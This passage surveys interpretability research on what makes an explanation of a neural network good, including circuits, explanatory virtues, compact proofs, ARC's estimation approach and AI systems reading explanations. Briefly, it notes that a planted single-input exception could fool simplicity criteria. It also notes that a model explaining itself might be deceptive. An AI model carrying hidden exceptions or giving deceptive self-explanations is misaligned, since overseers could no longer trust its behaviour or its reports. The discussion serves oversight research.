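Adolfi and colleagues want circuits to be "efficiently queriable", meaning short descriptions that help people answer questions and intervene in the network. They call a circuit's uses its affordances, which differ between types of circuit. A sufficient circuit can replace the network for a given behaviour, while a patched circuit shows which neurons to change to steer the network. A quasi-minimal circuit is less useful because only one of its breaking points is known.

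They describe the smallest sufficient circuit as the shortest description of a behaviour, but it is the shortest only among circuits. In the network with 30 bits, the only circuit that is faithful on every input is the whole network, with all 30 hidden neurons, although one line is enough to state what the network does. For example, if we drop some hidden neurons and the earliest one missing is the eleventh, the answer is wrong on an input with eleven ones, because all the later neurons are at zero and can't make up for the loss.

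Adolfi and colleagues take the phrase "a way of making an explanation tractable" from Cao and Yamins's *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), where it refers to a level of description between the individual parts and the overall behaviour. The network above has such a level: the hidden neurons encode the number of ones in the input, and the output weights make the output alternate between zero and one as that number rises. From this description we can work out that without the eleventh neuron the network is still right on every input with up to ten ones. We couldn't learn this from the one-line rule or the table, because neither includes the neurons.

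Cao and Yamins require an explanation to be "cognitively manipulable", so that people can see what follows from it, either directly or with tools for querying it. Their example is V1, an early visual area of the brain. A short formula describes its neurons as detectors of edges at various angles, and anyone who knows the formula can see what would happen if some angles were missing. A more accurate model can be harder to use. A deep network trained to recognise objects predicts the same neurons better than the formula does, but nobody can foresee its behaviour by looking at it. The network still helps explain why V1 detects edges, since later stages need edges to recognise objects.

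In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask which of two competing explanations researchers should prefer. They collect criteria from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues, and consider three of them the most important:

- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, which is how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity.

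Suppose we have run the network on a million of its inputs. A table of the results predicts nothing about the other 99.9%, and we could fill in the missing rows with anything without making the table fit the observations any worse. The rule predicts the outputs for all of those inputs, and changing "odd" to "even" would ruin its fit. The list of weights is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a "straightforward explanation", meaning one that gives the network's own computation. They consider it valid and completely accurate, but not a good explanation, because it compresses nothing.

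Simplicity is hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of things mentioned in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that can generate it. By the last measure, the table of 2^30 rows is about as simple as the rule, because a few lines of code can print it. This measure doesn't count the program's running time, and no algorithm can compute it for every explanation.

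They regard the virtues as reliable signs of truth, which is doubtful if someone may have tampered with the network. If somebody had planted an exception for a single input, simplicity would wrongly favour the one-line rule over the longer rule that includes the exception.

Other accounts limit the work of checking or using an explanation. A compact proof must be quick to verify, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. In the no-coincidence conjecture, the advice string must have polynomial length, and a program must be able to check it in polynomial time. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) matching sampling principle limits the length of an explanation and the time an algorithm can take to make an estimate from it.

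| Account | Finding | Stating | Checking | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queriable circuits | No limit | Limited | No limit | Limited |
| Cognitive manipulability | No limit | No limit | No limit | Limited |
| Explanatory virtues | No limit | Limited | No limit | No limit |
| Compact proofs | No limit | Limited | Limited | No limit |
| Advice strings | No limit | Limited | Limited | No limit |
| Matching sampling | Limited only in the "train and explain" version | Limited | No limit | Limited |

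Almost all these accounts omit how much computation it takes to find an explanation, which is the subject of most of the hardness theorems. The theorems therefore do not contradict the accounts. A small circuit can be NP-hard to find and still be very useful once found. But knowing what makes an explanation good gives no reason to expect that anyone will find one.

### Whether a person has to follow it

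The time it takes to use an explanation also depends on who or what uses it. A computer does the 930 multiplications in about a microsecond, while a person with pencil and paper might need an hour.

Barez and colleagues describe one way to measure an explanation's benefit, which is to subtract how often people predict a model correctly without it from how often they do so with it. The one-line rule would raise people's success from 50% to nearly 100%, a gain of nearly 0.5. The full table would do equally well unless the test had a time limit, so this measure can miss the effort of using an explanation. Simplifying a model also does not guarantee that people will understand it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out that a linear model built on convoluted features can be more opaque than a deep network.

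In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that in a complex environment, a model that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation lets us compute the probability the model assigns to every possible answer. We can then reconstruct the right answer from the explanation plus a correction, which is longer when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. The explanation and correction together cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that computes the right answer from the question. If that program is long and the model usually assigns the right answer a high probability, the explanation must be long.

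This requirement is weak when applied to one answer at a time. A program can always print the answer in full, so the theorem never requires an explanation to be much longer than a typical answer. The requirement is stronger when applied to many answers at once. For example, the table of a million random yes/no answers in an earlier section almost certainly has no short description. The network with 30 bits does have one, because a single short program gives all its answers.

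Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts that matter for an application. ARC prefers to give up the requirement that humans understand the explanation, so its plan doesn't need one that fits into a person's short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers are unlikely to find such an explanation for a very large model.

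Most of the field still wants explanations for people. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, makes them part of mechanistic interpretability's primary goal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, supports this goal by comparing a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as its track record. An estimate computed from an unreadable explanation leaves people in a similar position, since they have to trust the estimator. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also fear that as AI systems make more discoveries, people will become "epistemically disempowered" and live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. Readable explanations would let people learn what these systems have discovered.

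This hope rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that it is true, and they leave a precise statement of it to future work.

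A more practical reason to want a human reader is that a person who understands a mechanism may notice a problem nobody had asked about, such as an extra neuron that responds to only one input. ARC's estimator would return only the requested quantity.

The best argument for ARC's side is that people can check an estimate against the truth when they can measure it, while a feeling of understanding may be mistaken. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* itself describes two published explanations of the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. An explanation written for a program to use can also include the thousands of exceptions that a person would have to leave out, and the dangerous cases may be among them.

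Cao and Yamins allow people to query an explanation with tools, and explanatory optimism allows memory aids, so neither requires anyone to hold the whole explanation in mind. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person must be able to follow the steps from the question to the answer. That depends on what the explanation is for. A good estimate of how often a model fails may be enough to decide against releasing it, but repairing the model requires knowing which parts to change.

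### When an AI system does the reading

Some recent work designs explanations for AI readers. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent small prediction models for tables of data. Each prediction model comes with a text description of its fitted values. GPT-4o, a language model, answered questions using only this text, such as what the prediction model predicts for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

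In one example, the text was a linear equation with three features. GPT-4o answered three of four questions correctly but could not work out which input would produce a given output, even though the equation contained everything it needed. Singh and colleagues note that a decision tree would have made the answer easier to see, because its endpoints list the predicted values. Some questions can thus be hard to answer from a short and complete explanation, even for a machine. The score also depends on the reader, and models far stronger than GPT-4o were available in 2026.

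TabPFN, a neural network, predicted best among the standard models but scored only 0.17 for interpretability. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 but predicted much worse. One of the new models predicted almost as well as TabPFN and scored 0.71. AI agents that used the new models also did 8% to 73% better on a data analysis benchmark judged by GPT-4o. But these models have at most 50 input features, so the results do not show that an AI system could read an explanation of a large language model.

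A model can also explain itself to people in conversation, as Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would track what the person understands and adapt its explanations, perhaps teaching concepts that no human had before, which could make alien concepts less of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations may be less complete than other methods, and less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive.

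Having a separate AI system read a long explanation avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but people still have to decide whether to believe the reader, and how hard that is depends on what it reports. Suppose the reader studies a network meant to follow the odd-number rule on 300 bits. If it reports an input on which the network breaks the rule, anyone can confirm this by running the network once, even if they don't trust the reader. If it reports that no such input exists, they need a proof or have to trust the reader. If a short enough proof exists, the reader could write that as well, and a proof checker could verify it without any person following the steps.
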